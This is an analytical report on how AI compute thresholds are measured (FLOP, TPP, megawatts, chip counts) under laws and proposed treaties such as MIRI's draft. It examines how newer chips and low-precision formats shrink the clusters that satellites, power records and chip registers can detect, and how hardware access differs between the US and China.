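| Megawatts | Power draw or capacity | A meter reading | None |

Only a limit on training FLOP applies directly to a model. Limits in the other units apply to equipment, so the training compute they allow also depends on how long the equipment runs. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s could do 10^27 operations in 116 days at full speed.

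### What the laws count

The main laws that regulate AI models by compute count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes its use in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since put the same figure into law. All of these thresholds trigger duties rather than ban training runs above a certain size.

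The laws mostly ignore number format. The EU AI Act's Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, whatever their length. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its guidelines that developers should count all operations equally, regardless of precision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't adjust for format either, but they count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The EU definition omits integer operations, so, read literally, it would let a developer who trained entirely in integer arithmetic use any amount of compute and stay below the threshold, although the Commission could still classify the model by its capabilities.

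Counting operations equally in every format makes sense if each contributes about as much to a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission by outside experts, recommends equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations in 32 and 16 bits perform almost equally well. The case for it is weaker for 4-bit training. If rounding wastes about a third of a 4-bit run's compute, each operation is worth about two-thirds of a 16-bit one, and equal counting overstates the run's useful compute by a factor of 1.5. Weighting operations by bit length would be less accurate, because it would count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one and understate the run's useful compute by a factor of 2.7.

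For one-bit models, Erben and colleagues do not count every operation equally. They note that BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions, uses 0.20 picojoules where 16-bit arithmetic uses 7.66. They suggest from this ratio that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16. This amounts to weighting operations by energy. A run that the usual formula puts at 10^26 operations would then count as only 2.6×10^24, well below the EU threshold. The discrepancy matters little in practice while nobody can train a large model with one-bit arithmetic throughout.

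Number format also affects the result when a developer estimates training compute by multiplying its chips' combined peak speed by time and utilization. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 operations. The same number of chip-hours on Rubins, at the same utilization, would give 2.7×10^24 operations in BF16 and 2.3×10^25 in FP4. The FP4 run would use more than twice the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties.

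The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent, but using Rubin's BF16 peak for an FP4 run would produce an 8.75-fold error. The error cancels out if the developer also measured utilization against the BF16 peak. Developers may instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, a calculation that doesn't depend on the number format. Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and combining the results. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4.

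### What the proposed agreements count

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "regulated" means that the activity needs a license or monitoring.

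| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Clusters banned above | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limits on speed are hard to apply unless they specify a number format. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s takes about 100 H100s in BF16 or about 50 in FP8. It takes 25 Rubins in BF16 but only three in FP4. A licensing rule meant for hundred-chip clusters could therefore apply to someone who owns three chips.

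Like these proposals, the AI laws above set no limit on power. Laws that apply to data centers above a power threshold are mostly about electricity. The EU requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, and Texas has special grid rules for customers that draw 75 MW or more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, considers a power threshold for AI, which would require countries to declare every data center above about 5 MW, but argues that tracking chips would work better.

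### How MIRI's draft counts a training run

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors. They would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, which would stop developers from greatly improving the models they already have.

The draft counts a run's operations in two ways, as a raw total and as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and uses the higher figure. It doesn't specify how to convert between formats. The obvious method is to scale by bit length, so that a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations and a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of one. The table applies this method to three runs of 8×10^23 operations.

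| Format | 16-bit equivalent | Raw total | Counted as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.6×10^24 | 8×10^23 | 1.6×10^24 | Banned |
| BF16 | 8×10^23 | 8×10^23 | 8×10^23 | Needs approval |
| FP4 | 2×10^23 | 8×10^23 | 8×10^23 | Needs approval |

The rule counts each operation in a short format once and gives more weight to operations in longer formats. Since large runs now do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, the rule will nearly always produce the raw total, as the EU's does.

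### How it counts a cluster

The draft would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared site that inspectors monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few private individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training on so few chips is also slow. In FP8 at 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 operations, the level that needs approval, and two years to do 10^24, the level that is banned. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the first level but would find it impractical to reach the second.

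The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FP16 operations per second or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP, a measure that American export controls on chips also use, is:

**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number**

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) in FP16 is 990 teraFLOP/s × 16 bits = 15,840. FP8 gives almost the same result because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. TPP works well for any chip that follows this pattern, but the GB300 and Rubin don't follow it.

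The next table gives each chip's TPP and the number of chips that fit under the draft's cap of 253,440. The chip counts use the highest TPP for each chip. The last column shows how long those chips would take to perform 10^22 operations in their fastest format, at the same 50 percent utilization.

| Accelerator | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | Chips under the cap | Days to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
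| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | – | 16 | 7.3 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 6 | 3.9 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 1 | 6.6 |

The draft doesn't specify which TPP to use when a chip has different values for different number formats. Using the highest seems sensible, since the owner can choose the format. An owner who wanted to keep more chips unmonitored would argue for using the BF16 value.

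### How many H100s one Rubin is worth

A single Rubin can count as anything from 4 to 35 H100s, depending on which speeds are compared.

| Comparison | H100s per Rubin | Rubins under the 16-H100 cap |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed of both chips | 4.0 | 3 |
| Highest TPP of both chips | 8.8 | 1 |
| Fastest format of each (FP4 and FP8) | 17.7 | 0 |
| Rubin in FP4, H100 in FP16 | 35 | 0 |

A fourth Rubin would put the owner just 1 percent over the cap if chips are compared by BF16 speed. Under either of the last two comparisons, a single Rubin in an office would count as a cluster, and the owner would have to move it to a monitored site.

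The last comparison is the least defensible because it counts the speed Rubin gains from a short format but not the speed the H100 gains from its own. The mistake is easy to make because the draft states the cap as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s as well as in TPP, and a reader who compared Rubin's advertised FP4 speed with that figure would get 35.

Measured training speeds are more consistent with the two lower values. If we multiply NVIDIA's gains from the H100 to Blackwell and from Blackwell to Rubin, a Rubin is worth up to 9 H100s on DeepSeek-V3 and between 4 and 5 on dense models. TPP therefore gives a reasonable upper estimate for current software.

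Lowering the cap from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents would bar anyone from owning even a single Rubin outside a monitored site, because a cap of 8 is a TPP of 126,720, less than one Rubin has. Scher and colleagues say the cap might have to come down, for example to 8. *Article II*, a shorter treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It*, also sets the cap at 16 but notes that this is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

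### Whether the two rules agree

Under the draft, a 4-bit operation counts in full toward the limit on a training run, but the cluster cap uses TPP, which gives 4-bit speed a quarter of the weight of 16-bit speed. An owner who stays under the cluster cap can therefore reach the training limits sooner by using FP4.

At 50 percent utilization, six GB200s or four GB300s would do 10^24 operations in a little over a year, about half the time that Scher and colleagues calculated for 16 H100s. The cap is equivalent to 1.8 Rubins, which would take exactly a year. Because chips come in whole numbers, the owner could have only one, which would take 1.8 years, close to the H100 figure. Three Rubins, which the BF16 comparison allows, would take a little over seven months.

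All of these times are optimistic because they assume 50 percent utilization, which nobody has shown in FP4. Training in FP4 falls further short of peak speed than training in BF16. TPP partly corrects for this by giving 4-bit speed a lower weight, though the correction will become too large if software brings FP4 training closer to its peak. A count of operations already done needs no such correction, so there is a case for using different weights in the two rules.

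Negotiators who preferred a single standard could write the cluster cap in FLOP/s and rate every chip in the fastest format it supports for training. The cap would then be about 3.2×10^16 FLOP/s, the FP8 speed of 16 H100s. No set of chips within that cap could reach 10^24 operations in under a year, even at full utilization. However, this standard would count a Rubin as 17.7 H100s, roughly two to four times its measured value.

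### The case for megawatts

A megawatt limit avoids all these disputes about formats, and inspectors can check it from outside the building. Readings are hard to fake, so the main way to cheat is to use a power supply the inspectors don't know about.

Power also sets an upper bound on compute, provided that the inspectors know the most efficient chip in existence:

**most compute possible = energy used × peak operations per joule of the best chip**

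The bound assumes that every joule reaches an accelerator running at full speed. Rubin in FP4 does at most 19 trillion operations per joule. A 10 MW site uses about 3.2×10^14 joules in a year, so it can do no more than 6×10^27 operations a year, regardless of which chips it has or what its owner claims.

But the bound is very loose. With a facility overhead of 2.44 and 40 percent utilization, the same site full of Rubins would do about 10^27 operations. With H100s training in BF16, it would do about 7×10^25, less than an eightieth of the bound. An agreement that relied on the bound would have to treat every site as if it had the best chips and wasted nothing.

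| Annual training limit | Site power that guarantees it | Power an H100 site would need to reach it in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 MW | 137 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16 kW | 1.4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 kW | 137 kW |

A limit of 1.6 megawatts might be workable for an agreement that bans runs of 10^27 operations, though it would shut down many harmless data centers. For the ban at 10^24 in MIRI's draft, the guaranteed limit is less than the power of one Rubin. Inspectors could allow more by assuming realistic overhead and utilization, but the limit would then be an estimate rather than a guarantee. Both versions would need revision whenever a better chip appears. A state that had secretly designed a more efficient chip could exceed the bound unnoticed.

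Limiting megawatts has another drawback for an agreement like MIRI's, which aims to stop large training runs while letting people keep using existing models. Running existing models also takes power, so a power limit restricts that too. A limit on training FLOP lets owners run as many chips as they like for permitted work, as long as inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

Power measurements work much better for proving that chips are off. The draft requires owners to switch off AI hardware when inspectors can't verify its use. A power reading close to zero rules out large-scale training, whatever the chip generation or number format. For chips in use, Scher and colleagues list power measurements as one possible check, alongside cameras, network measurements and rerunning parts of the declared work.

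### The case for chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips largely because a state could divide up its compute. It could train a single model across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of at one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, and hundreds of ordinary data centers draw more than that. Scher and Thiergart think even a 30 percent cost penalty would not deter a government determined to break an agreement. Such a run would escape a power limit on each site, but a register of chips would still show all 100,000. Small sites also get harder to notice as chips improve.

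Chips are also closer to what an agreement is meant to control. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. A rule that made countries declare all sites above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway, so Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the chips from the start.

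Chips are easiest to track from production. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips, and a handful of companies supply their memory and manufacturing equipment. Inspectors who follow each chip from the factory know its type as well as its location, information they can't get from a power meter. Koopmanschap and Barten add that this tracking works even for very small prohibited clusters, because inspectors follow individual chips and don't have to recognize a suspicious building.

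However, tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. A state that hid some of these before joining an agreement could train on them without appearing in any production record. The hidden chips would still need electricity, so looking for unexplained power use remains worthwhile.

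A register also needs a definition of an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the criteria from US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The US government has had to revise those criteria once. If training on large numbers of gaming GPUs became practical, the register would have to include consumer hardware, which would create privacy problems. MIRI's later draft tries to avoid the issue by adding up the capacity of any chips that could train AI, but that again requires a way to rate them.

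Capping the number of chips isn't enough either, unless the cap weights each chip by its performance. If a treaty let a country keep 100,000 accelerators and replace them as they wore out, swapping H100s for Rubins would multiply its peak speed by 4 in BF16, or by 17.7 if it used the fastest format on each. At constant power, the gain would be smaller because each Rubin draws 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power as an H100. An unweighted cap on chips is therefore looser than a cap on megawatts when chips get bigger.

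Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should monitor both chips and data centers, with chips as the priority. The two kinds of evidence complement each other. If a site declares 1,000 H100s, they should draw no more than about 1.7 MW at an overhead of 2.44. A reading of 3 MW would mean that the site has other equipment, or much worse cooling than expected, and would justify an inspection. A reading of 1.7 MW would not prove the declaration true, because 300 to 390 Rubins would draw the same power.

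## When a threshold-sized cluster becomes too small to notice

A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 50 MW of site power on H100s in BF16. On Rubins, it needs 15 to 20 MW at the speeds NVIDIA has measured so far, and it could need as little as 4 MW if FP4 software improves a great deal. Satellite images seem to reveal most data centers above about 10 MW, so better chips and software could let such a run fit in a site that looks like an ordinary building.

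### The power a run needs

The power a site must draw to finish a run on time is:

**site power = training compute × facility overhead ÷ (time × peak operations per joule × utilization)**

A training run of 10^24 operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on H100s in BF16, with an overhead of 2.44 and 40 percent utilization, needs 10^24 × 2.44 ÷ (8.64×10^6 × 1.41×10^12 × 0.4), or about 500,000 watts. The table gives site power in megawatts for 100-day runs. The ranges cover Rubin's two power settings, again assuming that the chip loses no speed at the lower one.

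| Run (FLOP) | H100, BF16 | Rubin, BF16 | Rubin, FP8 | Rubin, FP4 | Rubin, measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.5 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.15–0.20 |
| 10^25 | 5 | 3.2–4.1 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.5–2.0 |
| 10^26 | 50 | 32–41 | 7–9 | 3.6–4.6 | 15–20 |

The last column uses twice the GB300's best published speed on DeepSeek-V3 instead of assuming 40 percent utilization. A doubling is the largest gain that NVIDIA's first Rubin results support. The resulting speed is about 3,300 trillion operations per second, or 9 percent of Rubin's FP4 peak. Nobody has yet shown 40 percent utilization in FP4, so the FP4 column shows what better software might achieve.

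NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site suggests that Rubins need even less power. Each megawatt of that site has 400 accelerators, which at 40 percent utilization would do 10^24 operations in 18 days in BF16, 4 days in FP8 and 2 days in FP4. But with the fixed overhead, a megawatt can run only 178 to 228 Rubins at full speed, and they would take 32 to 41 days in BF16 and about 4 days in FP4. At the speed measured with current software, they would take 15 to 20 days, which is 7 to 10 times the two-day figure. H100s training in BF16 would take 50 days on the same megawatt.

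Small runs may soon fit on a single machine. NVIDIA sells a server with eight Rubins and a combined FP4 peak of 2.8×10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, it would take 103 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. The server probably has enough memory for this. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 operations suit a model with about 91 billion parameters. Training typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.5 terabytes for this model, and the server has 2.3 terabytes. Including its share of cooling and networking, it would draw 35 to 45 kilowatts. At the measured speed, the job would take between four and five of these servers.

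All these figures assume a deadline of 100 days. A state that breaks a pause while everyone else obeys it has less reason to hurry than a company in a race. If it took a year, it would need just over a quarter of the power. Even at the measured speed, it could then do 10^26 operations with 4 to 5 MW of Rubins.

### What gives a data center away

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100s, which they put at 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their main evidence is cooling equipment.

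A 10 MW data center sheds its heat through an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building this small is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

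At 1 MW, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or concrete pad like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. At 100 kW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its outdoor units look like those of any packaged air conditioner, a type used in about 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of the building, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

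Rubin's warm-water cooling, which can often work without chillers, may also change what analysts should look for. A 10 MW site would still need many outdoor fans to shed heat, but an analyst or a program trained on older sites might not recognize the new arrangement at first.

### How good the evidence is

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on one analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

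Four misses are too few to establish much, since a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, or it could fail gradually. This gap matters because a 10^26 run on Rubins would need an amount of power within it if software reaches 40 percent utilization in FP4, or if the state takes a year at the measured speed.

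The share of data centers that a classifier finds also doesn't measure how many other buildings it wrongly flags. If inspectors ran a classifier on a million commercial buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have a thousand false leads to check, perhaps to find one real site. A classifier that does well on a small set of test images could be much less useful for searching a country.

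Intelligence agencies have better images than the public does, as well as other sources, and may be able to find much smaller sites than anyone has shown in public. Public researchers also have not searched very hard. Epoch AI's catalog locates facilities with about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, mostly because it concentrates on the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Even after analysts find a site, its cooling capacity can be twice or half what their model estimates, depending on fan speed, so a site estimated at 10 MW could be anywhere from 5 to 20 MW.

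None of this accounts for deliberate hiding. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could put a data center underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would not look out of place. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. All these methods are easier with a smaller site. For example, several megawatts of waste heat would add little to what a large thermal power plant already releases.

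### What 10,000 H100-equivalents draw on newer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 MW as the same size, which is reasonable only for chips about as efficient as the H100. The table shows how much power 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw if the chips were Rubins. It uses an overhead factor of 2.44 for both chips, at which 10,000 H100s draw 17 MW. The first column lists ways to decide how many H100s a Rubin is worth.

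| Basis of comparison | Rubins needed | Site power (MW) | Share of the H100 site's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed of both chips | 2,470 | 10.9–13.9 | 64–81% |
| Highest TPP, or FP8 speed of both | 1,130 | 5.0–6.3 | 29–37% |
| Fastest format of each | 565 | 2.5–3.2 | 15–19% |
| Rubin in FP4, H100 in FP16 | 283 | 1.2–1.6 | 7–9% |

The site stays above 10 MW only with the BF16 comparison, which reduces its power needs somewhat. In the last row, which uses the least defensible comparison, the site is well within the range where Clymer's classifier failed. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1,000 watts per H100, which implies an overhead factor of 1.4. Applying that factor to both chips would lower every figure in the third column by about 40 percent and put even the BF16 site below 10 MW.

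In measured training speed, one Rubin equals 4 to 9 H100s, so the first two rows are closest to what an owner could achieve today. A cluster that trains as fast as 10,000 H100s therefore draws between 5 and 14 MW. Better FP4 software would move the power draw toward the third row.

Real sites show a similar change. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* puts the Chester site at 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW of computing equipment, or 9.3 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Google's Omaha site needed 11.9 MW per 10,000 in September 2026, and Epoch AI projects it will need 4.4 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's figures leave out cooling and compare chips by their 8-bit speed. On the same basis, Rubin chips would need 3.5 to 4.5 MW.

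### Which training runs drop out of sight

Efficiency gains weaken detection more for some agreements than for others. With H100s in BF16, a 10^25 run already needed only 5 MW, and a 10^24 run needed 0.5 MW. Satellites could never reliably find either, so an agreement with limits that low has always needed other evidence. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban runs above 10^27 operations. Such a run takes about 500 MW on H100s over 100 days, and 150 to 200 MW on Rubins at the measured speed. Even at 40 percent utilization in FP4, it would take 36 to 46 MW, still well above 10 MW.

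The runs most affected are those in between. The largest run that a 10 MW site can finish in 100 days grows as follows:

- 2×10^25 operations on H100s in BF16
- 5×10^25 to 6.5×10^25 on Rubins at the measured speed
- 2.2×10^26 to 2.8×10^26 on Rubins at 40 percent utilization in FP4

A state that trained for a year could multiply each of these figures by 3.65. Chips will also keep improving, and if compute per megawatt grows 20-fold over ten years, as in the central projection, even a 10^27 run could fit under 10 MW.

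Splitting a run among several sites would further reduce the power each one needs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make what they call a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that training across distant data centers will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large. If that assumption holds, a 10^26 run at today's measured speed could use ten sites of 1.5 to 2 MW, each too small to have the cooling towers that reveal larger sites.

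### Searching electricity records

Electricity records have the same problem as satellite images, because the number of innocent sites grows quickly as the power cutoff falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Using the geometric mean of each range, lowering the cutoff a hundredfold multiplies the number of data centers by about 26.

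Other customers also draw steady loads. At 10 MW, they include industrial plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. At 1 MW, they include large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, a data center is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. Inspectors could visit several hundred buildings in a year, but they could not visit millions.

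These searches also need the utility's cooperation, which a state breaking the agreement could prevent, and they miss any site that generates its own electricity. Wasil and colleagues think it should be possible to estimate a site's operations reasonably well from its energy use, though perhaps only accurately enough to catch large violations. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than ten if the chip and number format are unknown.

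Power monitoring is still useful against a large hidden stock of chips. If a state concealed 1.5 million H100-equivalents, they would draw 2.6 GW as H100s. As Rubins, compared by FP8 speed, they would draw 750 to 950 MW, as much as a large power station produces. The state could hide that much only by spreading it over 250 to 320 sites of 3 MW each, and each additional site would increase the chance that somebody notices.

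### Evidence that depends less on power

Chip records reveal a hidden cluster through the accelerators that are missing, regardless of how much electricity they use. But newer chips and number formats make this method less effective too, because a state would have to divert far fewer chips. A 10^26 run lasting 100 days at 40 percent utilization takes about 29,000 H100s in BF16 but only 830 Rubins in FP4. The number of chips falls by a factor of 35, much more than the power does, because each Rubin draws more power than an H100.

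Even so, a full register of chips would reveal a single missing rack, although Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a few chips are easier to steal in transit than many.

Current records are much less complete than such a register would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and enough for more than twenty simultaneous 10^26 runs on H100s. China had no interest in helping to enforce those controls. An agreement that China had joined might keep better track of new chips, but a large number would already be unaccounted for when it began.

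*Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that customer records and searches could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips hidden. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group, quotes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. Even if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, chip tracking can't guarantee that no one has enough hardware for a prohibited run, especially if the agreement's limit is low.

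Financial records become somewhat less useful for detecting a cluster as chips improve. At 2025 prices, 29,000 H100s cost roughly $900 million. The 830 Rubins that could replace them would fill 12 racks. At the price of GB200 racks, those would cost about $47 million. Rubin racks cost more than that, but the purchase would still be much easier to hide in a government budget. Customs records would show a dozen racks instead of thousands of servers.

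Inspectors inside a building can count accelerators no matter how little power the chips draw. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure they stay there. They consider this possible with existing technology, if states allow the access. Inspections of undeclared sites depend on leads. As satellites and electricity records produce fewer useful leads, more will have to come from chip records and from people.

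Efficiency gains probably weaken evidence from people less than any other kind. A smaller data center needs fewer electricians and technicians, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so fewer people know about the building. But the researchers who prepare the data, design the model and repair the run have about as much work to do whether the run draws 50 MW or 5 MW. Wasil and colleagues propose legal protection, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who report violations. They cite as precedent an American program for securities fraud that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case involving Merrill Lynch, it awarded three informants $83 million. A government determined to cheat could stop its researchers from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. The interviews would only help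 if inspectors knew whom to ask for, so there is reason to track where experienced AI researchers work.

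## Unequal chips: what the same megawatt gives different states

A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs 15 to 20 MW on Rubins at the speeds NVIDIA has measured. The same run would need about 86 MW at 40 percent utilization on CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei began selling in 2025. The United States and China would both have to sign a serious AI agreement, and they train on different hardware, so equal limits in megawatts would leave them with very unequal compute.

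### Why China uses different chips

American rules restrict which chips China can buy and which it can make. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to sell the fastest AI chips to Chinese customers. Related rules stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, from making comparable ones for Chinese designers. The smallest transistors also require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it can't ship to China.

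Huawei therefore relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC uses older machines and exposes some layers of a chip several times to get finer patterns. Its 7-nanometer-class process is about one generation behind the one used for the H100 and two behind Rubin's, and transistors made with older processes take more energy to switch. The extra exposures ruin more chips, which limits how many Huawei can sell but doesn't affect the power draw of the ones that work.

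### What NVIDIA removed from the H800 and H20

The 2022 rules applied to chips that exceeded two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of the links to other chips. NVIDIA designed the H800 to stay under the link limit. It kept the H100's speed in BF16 and FP8 but cut the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and it removed nearly all of the 64-bit arithmetic. At peak, an H800 does as many training operations per joule as an H100. It falls behind only when chips have to wait for each other's data, and good programming can avoid much of that waiting. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

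In October 2023, the US government dropped the test of link speed and limited arithmetic speed instead, measured in TPP (operations per second times bit length). It also limited arithmetic speed per unit area of silicon. NVIDIA designed the H20 to meet these limits, and it has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 57 percent of its rated power.

| Chip | Rated power (W) | BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 | BF16 (trillion FLOP per joule) | Memory (TB/s) | Links (GB/s) |
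|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 400 | 148 | 296 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

An H20 does about a quarter as many operations per joule as an H100. The US export rule limited arithmetic but not memory, so NVIDIA switched off most of the arithmetic circuits and kept the fast memory, which still draws power. For work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text for a few users at a time, the H20 is more efficient, with twice the H100's memory bandwidth per watt. A megawatt of H20s is therefore poor for training but good for serving models.

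The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### What China could buy in late 2026

American law now allows sales of much better chips than the H20, though few seem to have reached mainland China before August 2026, and NVIDIA has since stopped shipping them. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under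 the TPP limit at about 20,900, while the GB200 is far over it at 40,000.

The rule also requires that a chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so NVIDIA can't design a more efficient one to fit just under the limits. Shipments of each product to China can't exceed half of its American shipments, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples. Applicants must also report the chip's peak power at its maximum TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore collects both numbers needed to calculate operations per joule, although its limits use only one of them.

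At first, the US government licensed many AI chip sales to China. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the government had approved more than 879,000 by May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list all the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

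Part of the delay came from Beijing, which wants demand to go to Chinese chipmakers. The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Even then, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

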